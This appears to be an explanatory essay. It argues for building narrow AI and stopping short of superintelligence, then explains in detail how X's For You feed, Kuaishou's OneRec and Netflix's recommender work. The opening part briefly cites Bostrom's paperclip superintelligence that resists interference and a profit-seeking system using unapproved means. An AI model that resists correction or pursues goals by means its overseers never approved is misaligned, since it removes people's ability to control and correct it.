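# Narrow AI and Superintelligence: The Benefits of Task-Specific Systems and the Case for Stopping There

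## What narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence mean

Narrow artificial intelligence does one task or a family of closely related tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. General-purpose AI handles many unrelated tasks with a single model. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at almost everything that takes thought. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a clear trend towards flexible, generalist systems. Some researchers and campaigners, and a few developers, would rather society got the benefits of AI from narrow systems and did not build superintelligence. Their disagreement with others is partly about evidence and partly about words, since people on all sides use "general", "agent" and "superintelligence" in different ways.

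### The basic terms

Chess programs are the standard example of narrow AI. The most familiar general-purpose models are the large language models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They learn from vast amounts of text and can then draft a letter, write code or explain a tax form. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can perform, and adds that developers often adapt such models to particular domains. A product for lawyers or doctors may therefore look narrow but run on a general model.

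Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, classifies every existing system as narrow, even large language models, arguing that they only continue text according to statistical patterns. But Bengio and colleagues report that leading general-purpose systems write software and reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Calling both these systems and a chess program narrow leaves no term to distinguish them.

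Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Its exact definition is disputed, so there is no agreed example. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which makes autonomy and economic value part of the definition. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions, drops both requirements. Its nearest equivalent to AGI is a system at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

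In a later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use a different standard. They divide cognition into ten faculties and compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A model could meet this standard and still do worse than skilled practitioners. They also think existing benchmarks cannot show whether a system meets it, because attention, learning and social cognition are poorly covered and many good tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. A claim that AGI has or has not arrived means little unless the speaker defines AGI.

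For superintelligence the usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, required an intellect far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, with scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill all part of the test. No existing system meets this. Nor, on Bostrom's account, does the scientific community as a whole, which achieves things no individual could but is too loosely joined to count as one intellect. (Nobody can hold a conversation with it.)

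An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, with little human direction at each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the example of Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model that could view a computer screen, move the cursor and click. Tool AI gives people answers or performs bounded tasks, and pursues no goals of its own in the world. A phone app that translates a street sign is tool AI. Rehak objects that no current system is really an agent, since people set its goals and it has no intentions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an agent to have anything like human beliefs or desires. They think it matters for governance that the system acts towards a goal with limited outside control.

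### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Calling an AI system "more advanced" can mean that it does more kinds of task, does them better, or acts with less direction. Morris and colleagues separate these three qualities and grade skill in five levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person; "competent", "expert" and "exceptional" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults; and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. A system at any of these levels may handle a narrow range of tasks or a wide one.

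Stockfish, a chess engine, is both superhuman and narrow. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies from the current position, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and picks the move that leads to the best result it can force. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) remark in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human player, is not good at chess compared with the best computers. But Stockfish cannot play draughts, and it is not flawless at chess. A commenter on the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* says engines have long had a blind spot for fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has walled itself in and cannot be beaten.

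Bostrom called the extreme case of narrow AI a domain-specific superintelligence, which vastly surpasses people in one field and is useless outside it. Which systems qualify is a matter of judgement. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Bostrom wrote in 2003 that Deep Blue was not vastly better than the best humans even at chess, and Morris and colleagues place it one level below superhuman. Breadth is also a matter of degree. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays Go, chess and shogi, so it is broader than Deep Blue but still narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the two-way split between narrow and general for this reason and propose five levels of generality.

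Autonomy is another separate dimension. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, though they steer through traffic without anyone directing each turn. A chatbot that only answers questions is far broader but much less autonomous. Morris and colleagues hold that greater capability makes more autonomy possible but not compulsory, so the designer still chooses how much to allow. They place sophisticated recommender systems, which pick items for users by predicting their responses, near the low end of their autonomy scale, and they list radicalisation and targeted manipulation among the risks at that level. A narrow system with little autonomy can therefore still do harm.

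Bostrom was less confident that the choice would remain available. He thought specialised superintelligences might remain tools, but a general one would be able to make its own plans, and people should think of it as an agent. If he is right, a general superintelligence built only to answer questions may not stay limited to that. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre bases a policy proposal on similar properties.

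### How the systems learn

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the total and passes the output to the next layer. A big model may have a trillion weights, which hold what the network has learned.

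Nobody sets them by hand. Suppose a network has to judge chess positions. Engineers feed it a position from a finished game, and it outputs a 70 per cent chance that White wins, when in fact White lost. A formula called the objective turns the gap between prediction and result into one number, the error. For each weight, an algorithm then calculates the slope: how much the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

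new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Repeated over millions of positions, these small corrections produce a network that judges well.

Chess is an unusually simple case, because the rules define winning and winning is what the player wants. For most things people care about, no such record of success exists. A company cannot log whether an evening of scrolling did someone good, so it trains its system on clicks and minutes, which it can log. A measurable target that stands in for what people value is called a proxy objective. Training raises the system's score on the proxy even when this conflicts with the real aim. Morris and colleagues see this danger in a test of AI proposed by the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Profit is easy to count, but a system that aims only at profit may use means nobody would have approved.

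A transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences, such as the words in a sentence, a user's past actions or the amino acids in a protein. It turns each element into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that related elements have similar embeddings. For each element, the transformer then computes how relevant every other element is and blends their numbers in those proportions. In the sentence "the bishop took the knight because it was undefended", a well-trained transformer draws heavily on "knight" when it processes "it". Many layers repeat this operation, each working on the previous layer's output. A large language model is typically a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further. The range of tasks a transformer can handle depends far more on the data and objective its developers choose than on the design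 itself.

### The argument in four claims

The case for building narrow systems and stopping short of superintelligence comes down to this:

1. Narrow systems already bring large benefits.
2. Narrow systems can supply most of what people want from AI.
3. Whether superintelligence arrives, and when, is uncertain.
4. If superintelligence arrives, it could be catastrophic.

AlphaFold, breast screening and weather forecasting are the main evidence for claim 1, and Netflix's recommendations show a more everyday benefit. Social media feeds, including X's, fit the claim less well because a feed can do very well on its objective without making its users better off.

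Claim 1 can hold while claim 2 fails. A protein predictor might transform structural biology and leave most teaching and office work unchanged. The boldest statement of claim 2 from inside the industry is *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* by Suleyman (2025), who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team. He expects systems that lean towards single domains to deliver "almost all the benefits of AI, while avoiding the most extreme risks". His best example is a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of a set of hard diagnostic cases on which, he writes, doctors reach about 20 per cent at most. But the first application he lists is a companion that helps anybody learn, act and be productive, which does not seem domain-specific.

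Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, give a technical reason to expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. Computing power and energy are finite, so a system that spreads them over many tasks has less for each, and training one network on competing tasks can make it worse at them. The researchers grant that tasks with a shared structure can help one another. Their argument supports specialisation as an engineering choice, but not stopping at narrow AI, because they propose aiming for an AI that could learn to exceed people at any human task. *Just aware enough* (2026) argues on safety grounds that domain-specific systems are easier to explain, monitor and regulate because their scope is limited.

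The difficulty for claim 2 is that specialised systems may need general ones. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) treats superintelligence as depth in one field, and suggests that refining a general model might be the way to reach it. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes that a small coordinating model split each request among expert systems, with new experts added as needed. The combined system gets broader with each addition, even though each expert is narrow. Erler and Müller think no one can rule out that AGI would soon follow narrow superintelligences. Competition between general and specialised models in mathematics and protein design tests claim 2 most directly. Proposals for tool AI and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act test whether anyone can maintain a limit on AI once it is set.

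On claim 3, Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Acceleration could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Rehak sees no reliable evidence that current computer architectures can produce even AGI. Published forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades.

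Claim 4 is largely the problem of proxy objectives at a scale where nobody can correct the mistake. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose designers mistakenly make paperclip production its only goal, so it turns the earth into factories and resists interference. Suleyman writes that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. OpenAI's agent incident of July 2026 is relevant to claim 4, and the dispute over it is relevant to claim 3.

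Claims 3 and 4 are independent. Someone may think superintelligence centuries away and lethal, or imminent and harmless. A little arithmetic shows how they combine with claim 2. Let p be the chance that superintelligence arrives if development goes on, and c the chance that it then proves catastrophic, with a loss L. Let B be the extra benefit if it goes well. Stopping has its own price K, which covers enforcement and whatever general systems short of superintelligence would have added. Stopping is the better bet when

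p × (c × L − (1 − c) × B) > K

Claim 2 means that B and K are both small. Suppose B is negligible, and p and c are each one in ten. Stopping is then worthwhile if the catastrophe would do more than a hundred times as much harm as stopping, and human extinction would easily meet that condition. If claim 2 is false, B might include the end of most disease, and going ahead could be the better choice at the same odds.

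This is also why uncertainty about whether superintelligence will arrive soon can support either stopping or continuing. A low p shrinks the whole left-hand side, so a person who thinks stopping would sacrifice a lot can reasonably be unconcerned. Someone who thinks it would sacrifice little, or that the possible loss is enormous, can accept the same p and still want to stop. Bostrom thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of superintelligence soon would deserve serious thought. Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

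In 2003, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible. He accepted that it might be catastrophic, but he reasoned that somebody would eventually build it if it was feasible, and that it could cure disease and protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

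## X's For You feed: how a neural recommender models preferences

For You is the default feed on X, formerly Twitter. It mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't, and ranks them mainly by a neural network's predictions of what that person will do with each post, such as like it, reply to it, share it or report it. For You is a narrow system because it only ranks posts. It is also one of the few large recommender systems whose code anyone can read, so readers can see in unusual detail how software models what people want.

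X released the code in stages. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X released the first version on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised it. An update on 15 May added a small trained model that outsiders can run. On 13 August X added the numbers it uses to rank posts, which earlier releases had left out. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, lists these numbers.

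The word "weights" has two meanings here. Training adjusts the network weights, while people at X choose the score weights, which determine how much a predicted like counts relative to a predicted reply. The score weights are now public, but according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, the network weights of the live model are not.

Aras also found in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the May code for assembling the feed would not compile, because 16 of its files relied on a helper module that X had held back. In July, Musk promised to open all of X's code and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, readers have to trust that X runs the code it publishes.

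### Embeddings and matrix factorisation

The basic idea in X's system is older than its neural network. In the 2000s, much research on recommender systems concerned star ratings. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every film. Almost every cell is empty, because nobody has seen most films, and the recommender has to predict the missing ratings. Matrix factorisation gives each user and each film an embedding and predicts

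rating = average + user bias + item bias + (user embedding · item embedding)

The average is the mean of every rating in the table. The user bias is how far a person's ratings usually fall above or below that average, and the item bias is the same for a film's ratings. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies each number in one embedding by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results.

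Suppose a user has the embedding (0.9, 0.2). One film has (0.8, 0.1), so the dot product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Another film has (0.1, 0.9), which gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27. Suppose also that the overall average is 3.5 stars, the user tends to rate 0.2 below it, and both films tend to be rated 0.1 above it. The predicted rating is then 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.74 = 4.14 stars for the first film and 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.27 = 3.67 stars for the second, so the first is the better recommendation.

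Training starts with random embeddings and adjusts them until the predictions fit the ratings people have already given. If two people have rated many films alike, their embeddings end up close together, and the method recommends to one what the other enjoyed. The method needs no information about the films themselves. The first number in the example might track how violent a film is or some quality that has no name.

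A fixed embedding represents someone the same way at breakfast and at midnight, even though their interests may differ. Ratings are also scarce, because people have to stop and give them. Feeds therefore rely on behaviour, which people produce simply by using the app. This gave engineers far more data, but it meant the system predicted behaviour instead of ratings. Behaviour is a less direct sign of someone's opinion than a star rating, because forty seconds of watching may mean enjoyment, confusion or a phone left on the table.

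### From a fixed profile to a history of actions

In 2016, the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described YouTube's recommender, which split the job between two neural networks. The first cut millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and the second ranked them. The first network averaged the embeddings of videos the person had recently watched and computed a user embedding from the result, rather than using a fixed one, so a new interest could show up within a day. The second network ranked videos by expected watch time, since ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Large feeds, including X's, still divide the work between retrieval and ranking.

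An average loses the order of events. Watching three videos about bicycle repair and then one about bicycle shops suggests something different from watching the shop video first. SASRec, a 2018 model by Wang-Cheng Kang and Julian McAuley, uses a transformer to process a person's actions in order and predict the next item from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

Meta's HSTU (2024) adapts the transformer further. In an ordinary transformer, the weights an element gives the others must add up to one, so the blended result is much the same for a person who watched twenty football clips as for one who watched two. HSTU drops this requirement, so it can represent how strong an interest is as well as what the interest is.

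### One request, from start to finish

When someone opens For You, X's software first fetches their recent actions and the accounts they follow, block or mute. Aras noticed it can also attach a guess at the user's gender, with a confidence score, though the code doesn't show what the guess is for.

The software then gathers posts from two main sources, according to X (2026). Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the person follows. The other source, part of X's recommendation model Phoenix, searches for posts by accounts the person doesn't follow. Antipov reports that the August code also finds such posts with SimClusters, an older Twitter method that groups accounts into communities.

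Phoenix uses a two-tower model, made up of two separate networks, to find posts from accounts a person doesn't follow. The user tower is a transformer that turns the person's history into one embedding, and the candidate tower produces an embedding for each post. Both towers scale their embeddings to the same length, so the dot product of two embeddings depends only on their directions. The posts whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the user's go on to the next stage. Matrix factorisation also matches users to items by dot product, but here networks compute both embeddings afresh from current data.

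The towers are separate for speed. X can compute the posts' embeddings in advance, so each request needs only one new embedding and a search for its nearest neighbours. *Phoenix*, X's technical readme for the model, includes a demonstration with about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period. Given a user who has liked posts about American football, basketball and ice hockey, the model returns the 200 closest matches. However, the separation prevents the model from comparing a particular post with a particular past action at this stage, because it has only one summary of the person and one of the post.

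A request gathers a few thousand candidate posts in all, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code. Filters then use plain rules, without any prediction, to remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person wrote or has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words.

The remaining posts go to the ranking transformer. It takes as input a user embedding, the person's past interactions (up to 127 in the released model) and a batch of candidate posts. Each past interaction combines the post, its author, what the person did and where in the app it happened. For each candidate, the transformer uses the relevant parts of this history to estimate the probability of every action it covers. If someone often replies to one economist, and likes bird photographs but never interacts with them in any other way, the transformer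 can give the economist's next post a high reply probability and the next bird photograph a high like probability.

X prevents the transformer from using one candidate post to score another. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch, so X can store and reuse it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that a refresh within three minutes may use the stored set. But the transformer also can't detect when five of its top posts are about the same football match, so X has to deal with repetition after scoring.

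The published version of the model takes in identification numbers for posts, authors and users, but none of a post's words. X cannot keep a separate embedding for every post ever written, so the released model has a table of a million rows for posts and tables of the same size for users and authors. Two hash functions each turn a post's identification number into an apparently random row number, and the model combines the two rows. Many posts share one row with another post, but the chance that any given pair shares both is only about one in a trillion if the functions spread posts evenly.

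The ranking model can predict that a person will like a post without processing its content, just as matrix factorisation could recommend a film without information about its plot. It relies on who wrote the post, who has reacted to similar ones and what the person has done before. A separate service, Grox, does examine content. Aras lists topic categories, a quality score and a "slop score" among its outputs, and X says it handles tasks such as spam detection and policy enforcement.

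X calls the ranking model "Grok-based", after the large language model made by Musk's AI company, xAI. When X published the first version, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* objected that Grok's role in the feed was unclear. On this point the readme files are fairly clear. X took the transformer code from xAI's public release of Grok-1 and adapted it, with different inputs and the block between candidates, and it trains Phoenix on engagement data. The two systems share an architecture, and nothing in X's description suggests that they share trained weights. In the small released model, each transformer's weights fit into a file of about 3 megabytes, while Grok-1 has 314 billion weights. (X's two readme files disagree about the small model's exact dimensions, and the live model is larger.)

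Classifying AI systems as narrow or general by their architecture would therefore put Phoenix and Grok in the same class, even though Phoenix only ranks posts and Grok can discuss tax law.

### The weighted score

The ranking model's output is a set of probabilities, and a feed needs an order. X gets one by multiplying each probability by a score weight and adding up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

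The company's choice of weights can change which post ranks higher for the same person, even when the predictions stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.005 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.105 to B's 0.06. If the weight for replies rises to 10, B ranks higher, with 0.24 to A's 0.15.

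X's actual numbers turn out to have the same ratio. Antipov gives these values for August 2026:

| Predicted action | Score weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

With these weights A scores 0.075 and B scores 0.12, so B goes first.

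After the release, some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. The weights multiply the chance that this viewer will report the post, and the number of reports it has already received is not part of the calculation. Antipov relays X's figure that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At that rate, B's chance of a report would be below 0.00004, which would lower its score by less than 0.01. But if the model predicts a 1 in 2,000 chance that one viewer will report B, the penalty is 0.117, B's score falls to 0.003, and A scores well above it.

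The weights reflect both what X values and how rare each action is, because a rare action needs a large weight to have any influence. Some of the 40-to-1 ratio between the weights for copying a link and liking a post must come from rarity, and some presumably from a wish to reward posts that people share elsewhere. The code doesn't show how much each contributes.

Time spent on a post also has a weight, 0.004 per predicted second, which is small next to the others. Taken at face value, ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8 per cent chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating such sums as exchange rates, since they depend on how the model scales its predictions.

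X then adjusts the total. Posts from accounts the person doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the person does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent, a third about 44 per cent and a fourth about 34 per cent. These figures fit the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher. A further step trades a little score for variety among neighbouring posts. The software selects 50 posts, applies a last round of safety and visibility checks, and shows 35. Advertisements go in at the end, and they can change the order again, because X keeps them away from posts it rates as unsuitable company for a brand.

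In its May description, X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers define themselves, such as a rule that photographs deserve extra credit. The statement is reasonable for the predictions, which the transformer learns from data, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole feed. People at X chose the score weights, the 75 per cent and the author formula, and they can change them without retraining anything. In one documented change, they raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. According to Social Media Today, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5 in 2023 and a like had 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. The ratio is now 10 to 1.

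### Generative recommenders

X's retrieval step summarises a person as a single point and picks the posts nearest to it. Someone who cares about both opera and motorcycles may end up between the two, near neither. Generative recommenders produce a recommendation piece by piece, as a language model produces a sentence, instead of searching for nearby posts.

For this to work, each item needs an identifier that the model can generate piece by piece. Ordinary ID numbers are unsuitable because videos 48213 and 48214 may have nothing in common. TIGER, a 2023 system by Shashank Rajput and colleagues, uses semantic IDs, which are short series of codes computed so that similar items tend to begin with the same codes. One method finds the point nearest to the item's embedding in a fixed set of reference points and uses that point's number as the first code. It then subtracts the point from the embedding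 and finds the nearest match for the remainder in a second set, which gives the second code. For example, if an item is at (0.8, 0.1) and its nearest reference point is (0.7, 0.3), the remainder is (0.1, −0.2). The first code gives the item's approximate position, and each later code refines it.

The model then predicts the codes in order, given the person's history:

P(item) = P(first code) × P(second code, given the first) × P(third code, given the first two)

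If the probabilities were, for example, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the item's probability would be their product, 0.001. At each step, the software extends only the most probable partial codes, so it doesn't have to score the whole catalogue.

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced OneRec in 2025 to handle retrieval and ranking with one generative model. Wang, Liu and colleagues at Kuaishou (2027) describe its successor in *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, a paper for a data-mining conference that August. They ran the system on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil. Every video there has three codes, each with 8,192 possible values, which allows about 550 billion combinations for 25 million videos.

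Wang and colleagues first compared six methods on records from 50,000 users over the 60 days to 30 June 2026. Each method picked 512 videos out of the 25 million, and the researchers measured what share of the videos in a person's last recorded session were among them. The share was 0.5 per cent for a two-tower model, 3.1 per cent for SASRec, 3.4 per cent for HSTU, 13.8 per cent for TIGER, 15.4 per cent for OneRec and just under 15.7 per cent for the new system.

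The gap between HSTU and TIGER is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one dataset, and the company that built the winning system ran the comparison. The methods also represented the videos differently. The two-tower figure is weak evidence about X because it comes from a 2013 design. X's user tower is a transformer, which makes its retrieval closer to SASRec.

The new system's main idea is to use separate decoders for different kinds of behaviour. OneRec has a single decoder, the part of the network that writes the codes. Wang and colleagues keep a general decoder and add small specialised ones, each with its own portion of the 512 places. Their tests of single decoders show why this helps. The decoder trained for watch time was the best at finding videos people watched for a long time, but it found only 11.4 per cent of the videos people liked, while the decoder trained on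 likes found 13.4 per cent. In live use, people shared videos from the share decoder about two and a half times as often as those from the watch-time decoder, but watched them for less than half as long.

So the same histories yield different recommendations depending on which behaviour the designers choose to predict. On Kwai, "what the user wants" had at least three answers, one each for watching, liking and sharing. X makes this choice at the end, through score weights, while Kwai makes part of it at the beginning, through the number of places it gives each decoder.

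The live test lasted seven days. Kwai randomly assigned 14.64 per cent of devices to keep the single-decoder OneRec and 7.32 per cent to get the new version, which had extra decoders for watch time, sharing and new videos. Both groups used the same later ranking stages. In the group with the new version, usage time per device rose by 0.37 per cent, the number of users who came back after seven days by 0.19 per cent, the number of devices that posted comments by 0.52 per cent, and the measure for new videos by 2.09 per cent. All four differences were statistically significant.

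For somebody who spends an hour a day on the app, a 0.37 per cent increase is about 13 seconds. Random assignment makes it credible that the new decoders caused the increase, but the control group already had a generative recommender, so the test measures the value of the extra decoders, not of generative recommendation itself. The test also lasted only a week, and some of the effect could wear off. Kwai measured only what people did and didn't ask them whether the feed had improved, so it would have recorded the 13 seconds as a gain even if the user regretted them.

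### What the model has learned

All these systems, from the two-tower model to OneRec, estimate the probability that a person will interact with an item, given what that person and others have done before. They can do this very well, but their data come from people's reactions to items a recommender selected, which limits what can be learned from the estimates.

Suppose a new user would like one in five posts about chess and one in five about gardening. The feed shows five of each. By chance, the user likes two of the chess posts and none of the gardening posts, so the model predicts more likes for chess and the feed shows more of it. With more data, the chess estimate may settle at the correct one in five. The gardening estimate stays too low because the feed has stopped showing the gardening posts that would correct it. The system looks accurate from the outside because the user likes chess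 posts, as the model predicted.

X trains the live version of Phoenix continuously on real-time engagement data, so its rankings help determine its later training examples. This feedback is even more direct in Kwai's general decoder. Its training targets are videos that the app has already shown, so it partly learns to imitate earlier recommenders. Almost 30 per cent of the videos in the Kwai data appeared only once, which provides little evidence of who might enjoy them.

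Both companies try to weaken this loop. Kwai has a decoder for new videos, partly to help them get shown. X can lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. These measures collect some data that the ordinary ranking would not, but the loop remains because one place among 35 is too few to test every post the model ranks low.

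The model also has no data on why people reply to a post. A person may reply to agree, to correct a mistake or to express fury, and X's formula gives each reply the same weight of 5. The negative weights help somewhat, because tapping "not interested" is close to a direct statement of preference. Knight Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praised the 2023 formula for taking such signals seriously, but noted that better controls would be preferable. Most people who dislike a post don't press anything, though, and if they argue with it instead, the predicted scores of that post and similar ones can go up.

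There is some evidence that this gap exists on X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and then examined their feeds. For You was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that agreed with them. Surveys have their own bias, since people may describe the values they would like to have. Still, one would expect this result from a system that counts an angry reply as a success.

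A narrow model could use other data, such as people's stated values. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a person's feed by those values. Epstein doesn't regard it as a cure-all, because a feed that follows stated values too closely could end up reflecting the user's existing tastes.

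## Netflix: what better recommendations are worth

Kwai's trial measured the effect of adding a few more decoders to a recommender that was already good. Researchers at Netflix have tried to value a whole recommender by estimating how much less people would watch if the company replaced it with something simpler. The simplest personalised alternative they considered was matrix factorisation, a method used by the team that won Netflix's $1 million prize for better recommendations in 2009.

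Netflix subscribers pay a flat fee and, in the United States, choose from about 7,000 films and series. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, wrote that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, and that the recommender influences about 80 per cent of the hours people stream. Many viewers would have found the same series without recommendations, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure what the recommender adds.

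### Separating a title's appeal from its recommendation

Netflix recommends dating shows to people who like dating shows. When one of these viewers watches *Love Is Blind*, the recommendation may have led them to it, or they may have been about to search for the show anyway. Economists often measure demand by how sales respond to prices, but Netflix titles aren't priced individually.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of choice from the viewing of about 2 million US users over 35 days in early 2025. Each day, a user picks one title or watches nothing on Netflix. Every title has a score for every user:

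score = (user embedding · title embedding) + recommendation bonus

As on X, the user embedding comes from the person's history. The bonus applies only when the title is among the recommendations on the person's homepage, and its size depends on how prominent the position is. It covers two effects of a recommendation: people notice the title, and they take its presence as a sign that they might like it. The chance of picking a title is then

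P(title) = exp(score) ÷ (1 + sum of exp(score) over all titles)

where exp turns any score into a positive number and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Suppose the catalogue held a single title, and recommending it added a bonus of 1 to a user's score. For a fan with a score of −2 before the bonus, the recommendation raises the chance of watching from 11.9 to 26.9 per cent. For an average user with a score of −5, it raises the chance from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent. The same bonus therefore adds 15 percentage points for the fan and about one for the average user.

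To estimate the bonuses, the researchers needed to compare similar people who had seen different recommendations. Netflix adds some randomness to its homepage to learn about tastes. The researchers assumed that any differences in what Netflix showed people with the same recorded characteristics and history were as good as random.

The researchers tested the model against a randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of other titles. The researchers calculated where the lost viewing went. If the demoted titles lose 100 plays and one film gains 8 of them, the "diversion ratio" to that film is 0.08. The model was fitted only to users outside the eight groups. Its predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones and accounted for 73 per cent of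 their variation.

That is a good result for a model, because cast and genre have long been poor predictors of which films people choose. But the experiment changed recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Removing personalisation altogether is a far bigger change, so assuming the model would be as accurate there is an extrapolation.

### Replacing the recommender

Zielnicki and colleagues used the model to simulate three replacements for the current system:

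| Recommendations | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on Netflix on a given day. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles account for more of the total. Even random recommendations would reduce engagement by only 16 per cent, partly because people could still search and continue series they had begun.

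The 4 per cent could be too high or too low. The researchers used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a tuned one would probably have come closer to the current system. But the simulation also assumes that people would trust worse recommendations as much as they trust today's. The researchers think this assumption makes their figures lower bounds, which is reasonable for random titles but less certain for matrix factorisation, because that model was untuned.

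A 4 per cent loss is large for Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues cite internal estimates that it is about equal to what the company would have lost in 2015 by going back from matrix factorisation to popularity ranking. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2015 valuation as more than $1 billion.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

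People to whom Netflix recommends a title are much likelier to watch it than an average user who gets no such recommendation. In the example above, the fan's chance with the recommendation is 26.9 per cent and the average user's without it is 0.7 per cent, a gap of 26.2 points. The researchers split this gap into three parts:

- **Selection** is the fan's greater interest before any recommendation: 11.9 − 0.7 = 11.2 points.
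- **Exposure** is what a recommendation adds for an average user: 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 points.
- **Targeting** is how much more it adds for the fan than for the average user: 15.0 − 1.1 = 13.9 points.

On Netflix, selection accounts for 51.3 per cent of the gap, targeting for 41.9 per cent and exposure for 6.8 per cent. Exposure nearly triples an average user's chance of watching a title, but that chance is so low that the increase adds little. Selection reflects Netflix's success in finding people who already wanted the title, so it isn't an effect of recommending.

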